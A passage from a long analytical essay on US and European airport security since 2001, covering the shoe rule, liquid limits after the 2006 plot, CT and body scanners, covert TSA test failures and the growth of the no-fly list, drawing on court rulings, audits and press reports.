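For years, people who mocked airport security used the shoe rule as a favorite example. If Cuffari's auditors are right, they were partly mistaken, because at checkpoints with the weak scanners, X-raying shoes gave officers a chance of finding a bomb they would otherwise have missed. Officers could still have missed it, however. An earlier inspector general, Roth (2015), described failures of equipment, procedure and staff in covert tests at eight airports while the shoe rule was in force. The findings about shoes also don't address the other charge of theater, that an attacker can simply hide the bomb somewhere else.

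No shoe bombing is known to have occurred in the seventeen months since the rule was removed. This is weak evidence that the rule was useless, because a period this short would probably also pass without a bombing if the rule had been preventing rare attacks. Suppose that without the rule someone would attempt a shoe bombing once every five years on average, at random times. The chance of seeing no attempts in seventeen months would be e^(−17/60), or about 75%. Even if the average were one attempt a year, the chance would be about 24%.

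The longer record gives the critics more support. More than four and a half years passed between Reid's attempt and the general rule, and Europe has done without one for over two decades. PreCheck members have kept their shoes on since 2013. This suggests that shoe bombers are rare even where nobody routinely checks shoes, although for most of that time an attacker could not have known which checks would miss a bomb. The public has known since February 2026 that some scanners cannot examine shoes.

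The TSA had let PreCheck members keep their shoes on because it had vetted them first. In 2025, Noem extended the same treatment to everyone else, citing the screening equipment, but the tests called that part of her case into question. The department could have ended the rule one airport at a time, as testers confirmed that each airport's machines could examine shoes. Most travelers might have waited longer, but they would not have had to rely on an assurance about every airport at once.

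## The 2006 liquid-bomb plot and the limit on liquids

On 11 December 1994 a liquid bomb exploded under a seat on Philippine Airlines Flight 434 from Manila to Tokyo. It killed a Japanese passenger, Haruki Ikegami, and injured several others, but the pilots landed the plane on Okinawa. Ramzi Yousef, who had planted the bomb, had got off at a stop in Cebu two hours earlier. He had also led the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

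Yousef was testing a bomb for a much larger attack, the Bojinka plot. The judgment on his appeal, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Ramzi Ahmed Yousef* (Walker, Winter and Cabranes, 2003), described the plan. Five men would board twelve American airliners in Southeast Asia, assemble a bomb on each and get off at the first stop, leaving timers to set off the bombs on the next leg. Each plane could carry up to 280 people, so the attack might have killed more than 3,000. Philippine police discovered the plan by luck in January 1995, two weeks before Yousef meant to carry it out, after he and a partner accidentally started a fire in their Manila apartment.

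Within days, the FAA banned hand-carried liquids and aerosols on American airliners crossing the Pacific, according to The Philippine Star's *First plot to blow up US airlines foiled by Manila accident* (2006). Officials later eased the restrictions that followed the plot, according to the same newspaper's *4-hour check-in imposed at NAIA* (2006). There was no general limit on liquids for almost twelve years. Pakistan had arrested Yousef within a month of the fire, and officials may have thought the danger had passed.

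Kip Hawley, who ran the TSA in 2006, gave a different reason why the agency acted only then. He told Schneier (2007), in *Conversation with Kip Hawley, TSA Administrator (Part 1)*, that the 2006 plotters had designed a new kind of liquid explosive to get past existing checks, while screeners already trained to detect the kind used in the Bojinka plot. That may explain the TSA's timing, but not why the FAA let its own restrictions lapse in the 1990s.

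### The plot of August 2006

In June 2006 MI5, the British domestic security service, began intercepting the phone calls and emails of Abdulla Ahmed Ali, a British man who had just returned from Pakistan. By July MI5 was running its largest surveillance operation ever on him and his associates, according to Gulf News' *Terrorists brought to justice at cost of 100m pounds*. Late that month agents saw Ali visit an empty apartment in east London, so they broke in and hid cameras and microphones. On 3 August they filmed him and another man, Tanvir Hussain, preparing a soft-drink bottle to hold explosives.

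Police arrested 24 people a week later. *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v* (Thomas, 2011), the Court of Appeal's judgment on the case, records the prosecution's claim that suicide bombers were to carry bombs disguised as soft drinks onto airliners bound for North America, and that Ali had chosen seven flights by 8 August. But nobody had bought a ticket, and the bombs were not yet assembled.

Prosecutors found it harder to prove that the plotters had meant to bomb aircraft than that they had meant to kill. Ali, Hussain and a third man, Assad Sarwar, suggested that they had planned an explosion at a famous place such as Parliament or an airport terminal, or in a café, with few deaths or none. In 2008 a jury convicted all three of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on whether they had meant to bomb aircraft. In 2009 a second jury convicted them of conspiring to do so, and Ali received a life sentence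 with a minimum of 40 years. Juries convicted five more people of conspiracy to murder, but not of the plot against airliners.

The phone taps and hidden cameras would have worked as well if the bombs had not been liquid or the target had not been an aircraft. If the defendants' story about Parliament had been true, an airport checkpoint would have been useless. But surveillance on this scale is expensive. Channel 4 put the cost of foiling the plot and convicting the men at more than £35 million, and the Gulf News headline put it at £100 million. MI5 also diverted all its available resources to this group, which it could not have done for several groups at once. A plot it had not noticed would have reached the checkpoint, where officers had no quick way to tell a liquid explosive from a soft drink.

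### From a total ban to a clear bag

On 10 August the TSA banned nearly all liquids, gels and aerosols from the cabin. It exempted baby formula and medicines, which officers had to inspect. British Airways banned all carry-on bags on flights between Britain and the United States, according to AviationPros' *Security to Add Second Screening*.

The ban was easy to defend as an emergency measure, because members of the group who had not been arrested might already have had bombs. The authorities believed the group might have as many as 50 members, about twice the number arrested, according to *This plot is a rerun*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article that compared the plot with Bojinka.

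The ban was also very disruptive. Keith Jeffries, then with the TSA in Albuquerque, said staff had to empty barrels of toothpaste and shampoo every half hour (Santana and Grantham-Philips, 2025, *Airport security is poised to finally move on from post-9/11 era*). In one barrel he found a pair of shoes that a colleague had confiscated because the soles contained gel. Passengers began checking more bags, which strained the airlines' baggage systems.

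On 26 September the TSA replaced the ban with a limit. Travelers could bring liquids in containers of up to 3 ounces if all of them fitted in one clear, quart-size bag, and they could take drinks bought beyond the checkpoint onto the plane. The European Union's version took effect on 6 November and also covered Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, according to DW's *EU Baggage FAQs* (2006). It allowed 100 ml per container, and the TSA later raised its own limit from 3 ounces to 3.4 to match.

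### Why 100 ml, and why one bag

The European Commission's *Aviation security: EU acts against liquid explosives* (2006), a set of questions and answers, gives the fullest official explanation of the limit. The machines of the time could not distinguish liquids fast enough for an airport queue, so the rule had to cover all of them, including water. The only safe exemption was for amounts too small to make an effective bomb. The Commission based the limit of 100 ml per container on its explosives experts' advice that nobody could destroy an aircraft with a small quantity.

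The Commission recognized that a terrorist could carry many small containers and combine them, so it also had to cap the total. Its advisers thought a total of about 500 ml would still be safe, but adding up dozens of bottle sizes would, in the Commission's words, "drive screeners mad." In American tests, a one-litre bag packed with containers of about 100 ml held roughly 500 ml of liquid, because the bottles' shapes wasted the rest of the space. The bag therefore limits the total without any arithmetic, and it has to be transparent so that officers can check it at a glance. TSA guidance gives the same purpose for the single bag, and adds that officers can clear the bottles faster when they X-ray them separately from the luggage.

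Hawley described similar reasoning in the United States. After the arrests, the TSA tested variants of the explosive with national laboratories and consulted other governments to learn how much would bring down a plane. He said that anything in a small enough container "wasn't a serious threat," so there was no security reason to ban lip gloss or nasal spray.

The governments did not publish the tests, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The official reasoning is also only about saving the aircraft, not preventing every death on board. Yousef's test bomb, for example, killed a man without bringing down the plane.

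### Objections to the limit

The best-known objection follows from the Commission's reasoning. If one passenger could combine several small bottles, two could combine twice as many, and the rule doesn't stop them from sitting together.

TSA's *More on the Liquid Rules* called this "the tough one" and said that part of the answer was classified. In the public part, the agency said it wanted to deter attackers by making an attack so complicated that an intelligent enemy would think the odds of success too low. It relied on intelligence and the other layers of security to catch people the checkpoint missed. Coordination does give the police more to find, as it did with Ali's group. But that group had already planned to use several bombers, so the need for accomplices would hardly have deterred it.

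Hawley was more definite with Schneier. He said the agency's research had shown that combining small bottles into a bomb was "not a viable option," but he would not give details. One reader of the interview asked why the TSA then limited the number of bottles at all. The question is a good one, because the Commission had justified its bag by the danger that Hawley dismissed. Perhaps mixing the liquids on board was difficult but not impossible, and the cap was an easy precaution. In *Entries Tagged "TSA"*, Schneier remained unconvinced and asked why anyone could take 12 ounces of any liquid onto a plane if liquids were so dangerous. The official answer is that 12 ounces (about 355 ml) is too little to destroy the aircraft, but this answers him only if each attacker acts alone.

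Medicines are a second gap. When the TSA relaxed its ban in September 2006, it let travelers bring medicine, eye drops and saline solution in any amount, according to AviationPros' *Travelers Embrace Relaxed Security Rules*. Yousef had smuggled his test bomb aboard in a contact lens solution bottle, the kind of product the new rule exempted. The TSA could hardly ban medicine, and Hawley replied that officers were beginning to test exempt liquids with chemical strips and with hand-held detectors that worked through sealed containers. European screeners could ask a passenger to show that a medicine was genuine. The exemption's safety depends on these checks, which were practical only because few people carried large bottles of medicine.

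Schneier also pointed out that officers threw confiscated bottles into a pile beside the checkpoint, which he argued they would never have done if they had thought the bottles might explode. This objection is weaker than it looks, because nearly every bottle is harmless. An officer can reasonably believe that any one bottle is harmless and still want to keep them all off the plane, where an explosion could kill everyone aboard.

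The more serious part of his complaint was that a traveler who lost a bottle suffered no other penalty and could come back to try again. If officers catch an oversized bottle nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries seven times has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). The chance that at least one of seven bombers gets through on the same day is also 52%. Hawley replied that officers might question a suspicious traveler or search the bags more closely, so a failed attempt carried some risk. He said that officers who threw the liquids away had decided that the traveler was not a threat. But that judgment is about the traveler's behavior, and a calm attacker with a bottle that looked like shampoo might well have passed.

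### A temporary rule

The European Commission intended the restriction to last only until airports had suitable equipment to screen liquids, as it explains in *Liquids, aerosols and gels*. American officials also expected better machines soon. Hawley promised Schneier an automated system "in the near future." In 2008, according to TSA's *The Path Forward on Liquids*, the agency expected to have new X-ray machines in 500 to 600 of its roughly 2,000 checkpoint lanes by the end of the year, with better software to follow.

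Two years later, Pistole (2010), Hawley's successor, wrote that the TSA was getting closer to finishing the software. He argued that until then, the only alternative to the limit was to ban all liquids. He left out the option Schneier would have preferred, dropping the limit. Europe took a small step in 2014, when airports had to begin using special detectors on liquid medicines and on duty-free purchases in sealed bags, but other liquids stayed under the old limit.

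### How computed tomography changes the problem

Each point in an ordinary X-ray image shows how much of the beam passed through everything in its path. A thin layer of dense material can therefore look like a thick layer of something lighter, and a laptop can hide what lies beneath it. This made it hard for officers to judge a liquid inside a packed bag.

Computed tomography scanners, which airports had long used for checked luggage, take many more views. In one type used at Heathrow, the X-ray source circles the bag and the scanner takes an image roughly every half degree, or about 720 in a full turn, according to Scientific American's *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible*. Each small part of the bag appears in many images with different objects in front of and behind it, so a computer can calculate how strongly that part alone absorbs X-rays and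 use the results to build a three-dimensional model. Software then uses the model to separate a bottle from the items around it, estimate the density and composition of its contents, and flag anything that resembles an explosive.

If the software is reliable, officers no longer need to judge a bottle's danger by its size. Pooling is no longer a problem if the machine also detects explosives in small containers, and a large bottle of medicine can go through the same test as a large bottle of water. The scanner also examines everything else in the bag, so it is less specific to one plot than the liquid limit is. It cannot detect anything a passenger carries under clothing.

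In *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, a guide from the consumer group Which?, Baker notes that travelers must empty vacuum flasks because the scanners cannot see through the double layer of insulation. Some airports also search more bags by hand than before, because ordinary bottles and foods set off alarms. Heathrow's scanners do meet C3, a demanding European standard for detecting explosives, which is better evidence of how well they work than a manufacturer's promise.

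### Where the limit stands in late 2026

Britain has relaxed the limit furthest. By mid-2026, passengers at Heathrow, Gatwick, Edinburgh, Birmingham and several other airports could carry any number of containers of up to two litres each, twenty times the old limit. Luton and Manchester still applied the 100 ml limit, but passengers there could leave their liquids in their bags. The rule changed one airport at a time because each airport had to pass government checks before raising its limit.

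The European Union still generally limits liquids to 100 ml containers in a one-litre bag, according to *Restrictions on liquids and prohibited items list*, a page from Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. The Commission has approved a two-litre allowance for lanes with certified scanners, according to *Airport Security Screening Decoded* on Bags That Fly, an anonymous travel site and a much weaker source than the Swedish agency. The same article lists the price of a scanner as $300,000 to $500,000 per lane, which would help explain why the change has been patchy. A traveler who leaves Heathrow with a large bottle of sunscreen may have to give it up at security on the way home.

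The United States has kept its limit. In July 2025, a week after ending the shoe rule, Noem said that the size of liquids might be "the next big announcement." Price, the aviation professor who defends the checkpoint, said changing the limit needed much more careful study than the shoe rule had received. He said most airports' X-ray machines still had trouble telling liquids apart, and estimated that replacing them everywhere could take another decade or more.

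The TSA's plan of September 2026 is much narrower than Noem's remark suggested. It would let some PreCheck members bring full bottles of water through new lanes with three-dimensional luggage scanners, according to ABC11's *TSA considering allowing some travelers to bring water bottles through security* (2026). The 3.4-ounce limit stays for other liquids, CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026) reported. A senior official said the change would come within months at selected airports whose machines can distinguish water from other liquids. The agency lacks the money to install these machines nationwide, even for PreCheck lanes alone, according to FOX 29's *TSA may allow full water bottles through airport security for some travelers* (2026). The TSA had not named the airports when it described the plan.

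Limiting the change to PreCheck members makes sense as a way to ration scarce machines, but its security value is harder to judge. Vetting passengers gives some extra protection only if the scanners sometimes make mistakes in recognizing water, and British airports let unvetted travelers carry much more than water through scanners of the same general type. Price estimates that some American airports could still be enforcing the limit in 2035, nearly thirty years after the plot that prompted it.

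## The 2009 underwear bomb and the body scanner

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam with a bomb hidden in his underwear. About 290 people were on board, and the plane was descending into Detroit, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010). The bomb caught fire but did not explode, and the plane landed safely. The fire injured Abdulmutallab and two other passengers, according to the White House's summary of its review (2010). He later pleaded guilty and received four life sentences.

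Passengers and crew subdued Abdulmutallab, as others had subdued Richard Reid. People on Reid's flight stopped him before he could light his fuse, but Abdulmutallab had already set off his bomb when passengers and crew reached him. The aircraft survived because the bomb was faulty. If it had worked, they would probably have had no time to act.

Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, had supplied the bomb. It contained the same explosive that Reid had carried in his shoes eight years earlier. The main change was the hiding place, underwear, which neither the shoe rule nor the limit on liquids covered.

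A metal detector could not have found Abdulmutallab's bomb at any setting, because the bomb was nonmetallic. The machine produces a changing magnetic field and sounds an alarm when it detects the small electric currents that the field causes in metal. A more sensitive detector might have caught the hijackers' knives in 2001, but in 2009 it would only have produced more false alarms from items such as belt buckles. A thorough pat-down might have found the bomb, and a place on the no-fly list would have kept him off the plane, but intelligence agencies had failed to put him on any watch list.

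### How a body scanner works

Most body scanners use millimeter waves, a kind of radio wave that passes through clothing and bounces off skin. Antennas around the passenger send out the waves and measure the reflections, which a computer turns into an image of the body's surface. Anything under the clothes, whether metal, plastic or powder, also reflects the waves and shows up as a patch that does not match the body around it. An early rival design used weak X-rays in much the same way.

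The scanner detects shapes and cannot tell a bomb from a folded handkerchief, so an officer has to search the spot it marks. *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two ways a passenger can still board with a bomb. The scanner may fail to mark the spot, or the officer may search the marked spot and find nothing. If the scanner marked 80% of hidden bombs and officers found 80% of those, the two together would catch only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The scanner's detection rate in the laboratory is therefore only an upper limit on the checkpoint's detection rate.

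### The rollout

The TSA began trials of body scanners in 2007, two years before the attack on Flight 253, according to *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The attack sped up and expanded the rollout. In March 2010 the department said it would use economic stimulus money to put scanners in 11 airports by the start of summer and to have 450 in place by the end of the year, according to Business Travel News' *GAO Cites DHS Rush To Roll Out Advanced Passenger Screening Systems*. GAO acknowledged that the scanners had done as well as pat-downs in operational tests, but objected that the TSA had not weighed costs against benefits for either the original plan or the much larger new one.

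The agency had first planned to buy 878 scanners. After the attack it raised the number to 1,800, then cut it to 1,250 in 2012 and returned to 878 in 2013. By March 2014 it had installed about 740 at almost 160 airports, and by 2020 it had 962 at 340 airports. GAO reported that some of the early machines sat idle much of the time.

One reason for the cuts was PreCheck. A later audit, GAO (2019), describes how PreCheck members, whom the TSA has vetted, normally walk through a metal detector instead of a body scanner. A metal detector could not have found the Flight 253 bomb, so for these travelers the TSA relies on a background check to guard against nonmetallic bombs, which is defensible if the vetting is good.

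A scanner in Detroit would not have helped either, since Abdulmutallab boarded in Amsterdam. The security of a flight to the United States depends on the equipment and procedures at the airport where it starts. The American rollout made most sense as a defense against someone who copied his method in the United States.

### Privacy and false alarms

The early scanners showed an officer an image of the passenger's body under the clothes, and many people objected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued. In 2011 a federal appeals court let the TSA keep using the machines but ruled that it should have asked for public comment first. The agency published its proposed rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013), in March 2013, about five years after it began scanning passengers. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University,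 described the agency's supporting analysis as an attempt to justify a decision it had already made. Representative Bennie Thompson complained that the TSA had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on almost 1,000 machines without adequately considering privacy, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2014).

Software settled most of the privacy dispute. In July 2011 the TSA began installing a program that examines the image automatically and marks anything unusual on a generic outline of a person. Congress required the program in 2012, and every scanner in use had it by the June 2013 deadline. The TSA withdrew its X-ray scanners because their maker could not supply the software in time.

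But the software raised more false alarms than the human viewers had. In the laboratory tests that GAO analyzed, it wrongly flagged overweight and obese people more often than people of normal weight, and it had more trouble with turbans and wigs. Screeners no longer viewed images of passengers' bodies, but they patted down more passengers. A Sikh man who wears a turban can expect to be searched more often than other travelers.

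False alarms may also weaken security. The TSA requires a scanner to handle an average of 150 people an hour. The false alarm rate is secret, but if it were one in twenty, officers at each busy machine would make seven or eight fruitless searches an hour. Almost no officer will ever find a bomb this way, and it is hard to search carefully for something that is almost never there. When an officer finds nothing, the record does not show whether the machine was wrong or the officer missed something.

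Drills with dummy bombs can help keep officers alert, and the TSA ordered airports to hold them every week. GAO found that almost half the airports with scanners reported no scanner drill results from March 2011 to February 2013. Airports that did hold drills held between 1 and 8,645 each. TSA headquarters looked at each airport's pass rate but not at the number or difficulty of its drills, so a manager could get a high score by holding a few easy ones.

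The machines themselves received little more attention. Officers put a test object in each scanner before a shift to confirm that it is working, but this does not measure how often it would find a bomb. The DHS inspector general's auditors found in 2020 that the TSA had measured the detection rate before installing the scanners but not since. Officials said they could not use live explosives in airports, and the auditors suggested harmless laboratory-made substitutes. In later tests, the inspector general reportedly found in 2025 that some scanners cannot examine shoes, which suggests that the agency needed such checks.

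### The printer-cartridge bombs

On 29 October 2010, ten months after Flight 253, officials found two bombs hidden in printer cartridges on cargo planes, one at East Midlands Airport in England and one in Dubai. They were in parcels sent from Yemen to the United States. Officials found them after a tip from Saudi Arabia's security chief, and nobody was hurt. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula claimed responsibility a week later. Investigators suspected that Ibrahim al-Asiri had made these bombs and Abdulmutallab's.

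Within a year the plotters had moved from the cabin to freight, where nothing at a passenger checkpoint could have stopped them. Sending a bomb by parcel required no ticket or suicide bomber, and it left no attacker on board for others to overpower, as they had Reid and Abdulmutallab. A cargo plane carries only a few crew, so the attack would probably have killed far fewer people than destroying a full airliner, unless the wreckage had fallen on a town.

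The scanners probably did not drive the group to freight. In October 2010 the TSA was still installing its first few hundred machines, all in the United States, and both of the group's attacks began abroad. The group did not give up on nonmetallic bombs either. In 2012 intelligence agencies discovered an improved version meant for use on board an aircraft, and investigators again suspected al-Asiri of making it. He and his colleagues seem to have been trying several methods at once.

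Soon after Flight 253, Bruce Schneier argued again for intelligence, investigation and emergency response in Reason's *The TSA vs. Homeland Security*, and proposed paying for them out of the TSA's budget. The printer bombs support his argument, since the authorities found them through a tip and no checkpoint would have detected them.

John Roth, then the department's inspector general, accepted that intelligence can stop some plots that screening cannot, and listed the printer plot among them in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015). But he denied that intelligence could replace the checkpoint, because the agencies have never heard of most attackers or have misjudged them. He said seventeen of the nineteen hijackers of 11 September were unknown to the agencies. Nobody can count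 on having an informant in every group, and a lone attacker may tell no one. Roth concluded that officers must screen every passenger in some way.

### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

Roth's conclusion is useful only if screening finds bombs, which his own staff had just tested. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported for ABC News on 1 June 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a 96% failure rate. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned the TSA's acting head (Schneier, 2015, *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*).

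The full report is classified. The public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), describes tests of the body scanner, its software and the officers who respond to its alarms, but gives no figures. ABC News reported tests at dozens of airports, while Roth told the Senate there were eight, some with private screeners, and that the results were consistent at all of them. He also said some layers of security were "simply missing." Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that he told a House subcommittee the results did not surprise the TSA because its own tests had produced similar results.

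The TSA retrained its officers and opened an academy for them. Two years later the inspector general's office tested checkpoints again. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), a one-paragraph public summary dated 27 September, reports weaknesses in officers' performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations, all secret. Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017) quotes a source familiar with the report who, when ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark." CBS News' *TSA screenings fail to spot weapons most of the time, agency says* puts the rate at more than 70%. Nobody has published the number of tests.

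### What the failure rates measure

Defenders of the TSA often reply that testers know the procedures too well to represent real attackers, but this objection has little force against the 2015 and 2017 tests if the descriptions of those testers are accurate. Roth said his testers in 2015 were auditors "without any special knowledge or training." In 2017 the inspector general used secretaries and administrative workers, according to a source in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. John Pistole, then the agency's head, did tell Congress in 2013 that its undercover testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the protocols were, but he was talking about the TSA's own specialists. The testers in 2015 and 2017 did have less reason than a terrorist to look nervous, because they knew they would not go to prison if an officer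 caught them.

Officers sometimes did better in the TSA's own tests because they recognized the testers. Micah Zenko, a security scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a GAO audit of these tests in *How Not to Red Team*. At forty airports, officers did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than they had when local TSA staff ran them. Managers had struggled to find testers the officers wouldn't recognize, and had borrowed people from other government agencies. The earlier scores therefore probably overstated how well the officers screened.

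Small samples are a more reasonable worry, although less so for the 2015 tests than it may seem. If the 70 attempts had been a random sample of all such attempts, the true failure rate would probably have been between about 88% and 99%, which is terrible at either end. But the sample was not random. Eight airports cannot represent about 450, and the failure rate depends heavily on which items the testers carried and where they hid them, which is secret. The TSA has since tried to do better. According to GAO, in one set of tests from fiscal year 2016, TSA inspectors made 280 attempts at larger airports with a single type of threat, dummy bombs in carry-on bags. Those results are also classified.

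The apparent improvement between 2015 and 2017 is also hard to judge because the 2015 tests concentrated on the body scanner, while the 2017 tests may have used other items or other parts of the checkpoint. Chance alone probably wouldn't explain a fall from 96% to 80% if the second team had made 70 attempts. The source who gave ABC News the 2017 figure called it an improvement.

Even an accurate failure rate for the checkpoint covers only one layer of security. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (2018), Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated the chance that all the layers together would stop a terrorist organization from bringing down an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. They assumed that the checkpoint would disrupt 30% of attacks and arrived at 93.1% overall. When they cut the checkpoint's rate to 5%, close to the 2015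 result, the overall figure fell only to 90.6%. Most of the protection in their model comes from elsewhere, including the police, the passengers, and the chances that the bomb fails or the aircraft survives it.

A fall of 2.5 percentage points raises the attacker's chance of success from 6.9% to 9.4%, an increase of more than a third. The disruption rates are judgments, like the pair's earlier figure for the cockpit door. Their calculation shows that a system with a very poor checkpoint can still stop most attacks, provided the other layers are about as good as the pair assumed.

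Covert tests also do not measure deterrence, because every tester has already decided to try. Stewart and Mueller wrote in 2018 that no terrorist had attempted to bomb an airliner in the United States for several decades. That period includes the three years after news of the 67 failures, which might have encouraged attackers. Perhaps very few people wanted to try, or perhaps even a poor checkpoint deters would-be bombers, since anyone caught practicing with a real bomb cannot expect to go home.

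## The no-fly list and other checks on people

The no-fly list keeps people off aircraft regardless of what weapon they carry or where they hide it, but it works only if the government already suspects the right person and recognizes him when he books a ticket.

### From suspicion to the departure gate

The process begins when an agency such as the CIA or the State Department suspects someone of links to international terrorism. It sends the person's name and its reasons to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which keeps them in a classified database called TIDE. Analysts then decide whether the information supports a "reasonable suspicion" of links to terrorism and includes enough details, such as a date of birth, to identify the person. If so, they nominate the person to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012). The FBI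 nominates suspected domestic terrorists itself. The screening center reviews each nomination and decides whether to add the person to its database, which is what officials usually mean by "the watchlist."

Reasonable suspicion is a low standard. American police need it to stop someone briefly in the street, but they need probable cause, a stronger standard, to make an arrest. The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) reported that the government's guidelines required neither "concrete facts" nor "irrefutable evidence" to list someone. David Gomez, a former senior FBI agent, told the outlet that he would want probable cause before calling anyone a terrorist.

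Most people on the watchlist can still fly. The No Fly List is a subset of it, limited to people who meet further criteria about the threat they pose. People on another subset, the Selectee List, may board after a more thorough search. NCTC and FBI (2016) told Congress that in June 2016 the watchlist held about 1 million records, of which 81,000 were on the No Fly List and 28,000 on the Selectee List.

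Airlines used to compare passengers with these lists themselves, each in its own way and often without a date of birth. Secure Flight moved the job to the TSA. Airlines must now collect each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, which the TSA compares with the lists before the flight. Since April 2011, the TSA has also checked passengers against a larger part of the watchlist and sent anyone who matches for extra screening. It leaves out the rest because many records are incomplete and would match too many innocent people. If the system wrongly flagged one traveler in 100,000, it would stop about 25 innocent people on a day with 2.5 million travelers.

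The comparison also works only if the traveler books under their real name. Secure Flight therefore depends on the document check at the airport, and a good false identity could get someone past both.

Travelers who think the government has stopped them by mistake can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If a traveler's name is similar to that of someone on the list, the department can issue a number to add to future bookings so that Secure Flight can tell the two people apart. Someone who really is on the list has to persuade officials to change their minds about evidence he may never see.

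### The size of the list

Before 11 September, the FAA's no-fly list had 12 names. By 2006, when CBS News obtained a copy, it had 44,000, including Evo Morales, then the president of Bolivia. After a public backlash, the government cut the list to about 4,000 names by late 2009, according to The Intercept. EPIC, the privacy group that sued over body scanners, gives the number as 3,400 on its page *FBI Watchlist*. The list was therefore unusually short when Abdulmutallab flew to Detroit that December.

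The no-fly list then grew quickly. According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, it doubled in 2011 and reached 21,000 people, about 500 of them believed to be Americans. By August 2013 it had 47,000 people. Officials told Congress that it had 81,000 records by June 2016, fewer than 1,000 of them for American citizens or permanent residents.

The wider watchlist grew from 150,000 names in 2004 to about 1.8 million in November 2022, according to Senate committee figures that CBS News reported. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about 2 million people at the end of 2023. Figures from different years are hard to compare because some count people and others count names or records. For example, GAO counted about 755,000 records in May 2007, while documents leaked to The Intercept gave a figure of 680,000 people in August 2013.

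About 280,000 of those 680,000 people had no recognized affiliation with a terrorist group. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the entries were mistakes, because a lone attacker has no affiliation either. Critics still took it as a sign that the government was listing people almost at random.

In January 2023 a Swiss hacker, maia arson crimew, found a copy of the No Fly List on an exposed server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline. CommuteAir confirmed that the list was genuine and dated from 2019, according to Fortune's *TSA’s no-fly list was exposed by a hacker* (2023). Someone later posted it on a hacking forum. It had 1,566,062 entries, according to HotHardware's *Hacking Forum Exposes Entire US No Fly List Of Over 1.5M Names*, but these included duplicates, aliases and alternative spellings. That is about 19 times the number of records in 2016, which seems a lot even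 allowing for aliases, so the number of people listed may have risen too.

The leak also weakened the case for secrecy. The government generally refuses to confirm who is on its watchlists, partly because a terrorist who learned he was listed would know he was under suspicion. Anyone who downloaded the leaked file could check whether he was listed as of 2019.

### Looser criteria after Flight 253

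Abdulmutallab's father went to the American embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, on 18 November 2009, worried that extremists in Yemen had influenced his son. Two days later the State Department sent intelligence and law enforcement officials a warning that did not identify its source. On 23 November the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) added the son to TIDE, its database of known or suspected terrorists.

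Embassy officials recommended putting the suspect on the No Fly List. CIA headquarters and NCTC's watchlisting office decided they had enough information to keep him in the TIDE database but too little to put him on any watchlist. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that officials had interpreted the standards "too rigidly." Analysts did not believe they could give extra weight to a report from the field, even one based on a meeting with the suspect's father. The committee recommended simpler and more flexible rules.

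In the months after the attack, agencies reviewed people already in their databases and moved many onto the watchlist or the No Fly List. The number of American citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List more than doubled. New guidance in July 2010 loosened the criteria, according to The Intercept. From 2010 to 2013, NCTC created more than 430,000 records of people linked to terrorism and deleted 50,000.

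Abdulmutallab had fallen just below the threshold, so the government lowered it. Like the rules on shoes and liquids, this was a reaction to the last plot. The change should help with the next suspect whose family reports him, but it cannot help with someone unknown to the agencies, as most of the 2001 hijackers were.

It also addressed only part of what had gone wrong in 2009. The Senate committee listed fourteen failures, and twelve of them concerned intelligence that agencies had not shared, searched for or connected. One FBI analyst could not open relevant reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. Lower standards could make such problems worse by giving analysts more to read. By May 2010, NCTC was receiving more nominations than it could process, and it took until October 2011 to clear nearly all of the backlog.

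Other changes were easier to justify. Before the attack, customs officers at most foreign airports did not vet passengers before departure. People on the watchlist but not on the No Fly List could usually fly to the United States and face an inspector on arrival, too late to prevent an attack on the aircraft. In January 2010 the customs agency began checking passengers before they boarded at every airport with direct flights to the United States, and GAO found that this stopped hundreds more foreigners on the watchlist from boarding. The State Department could also have stopped Abdulmutallab by revoking his visa, and a better search of its records would probably have found that visa.

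GAO complained mainly that no agency was routinely checking whether the new system worked. Officials could count nominations and people turned away, but could not say how many of those people were dangerous.

### Mistakes and the right to an answer

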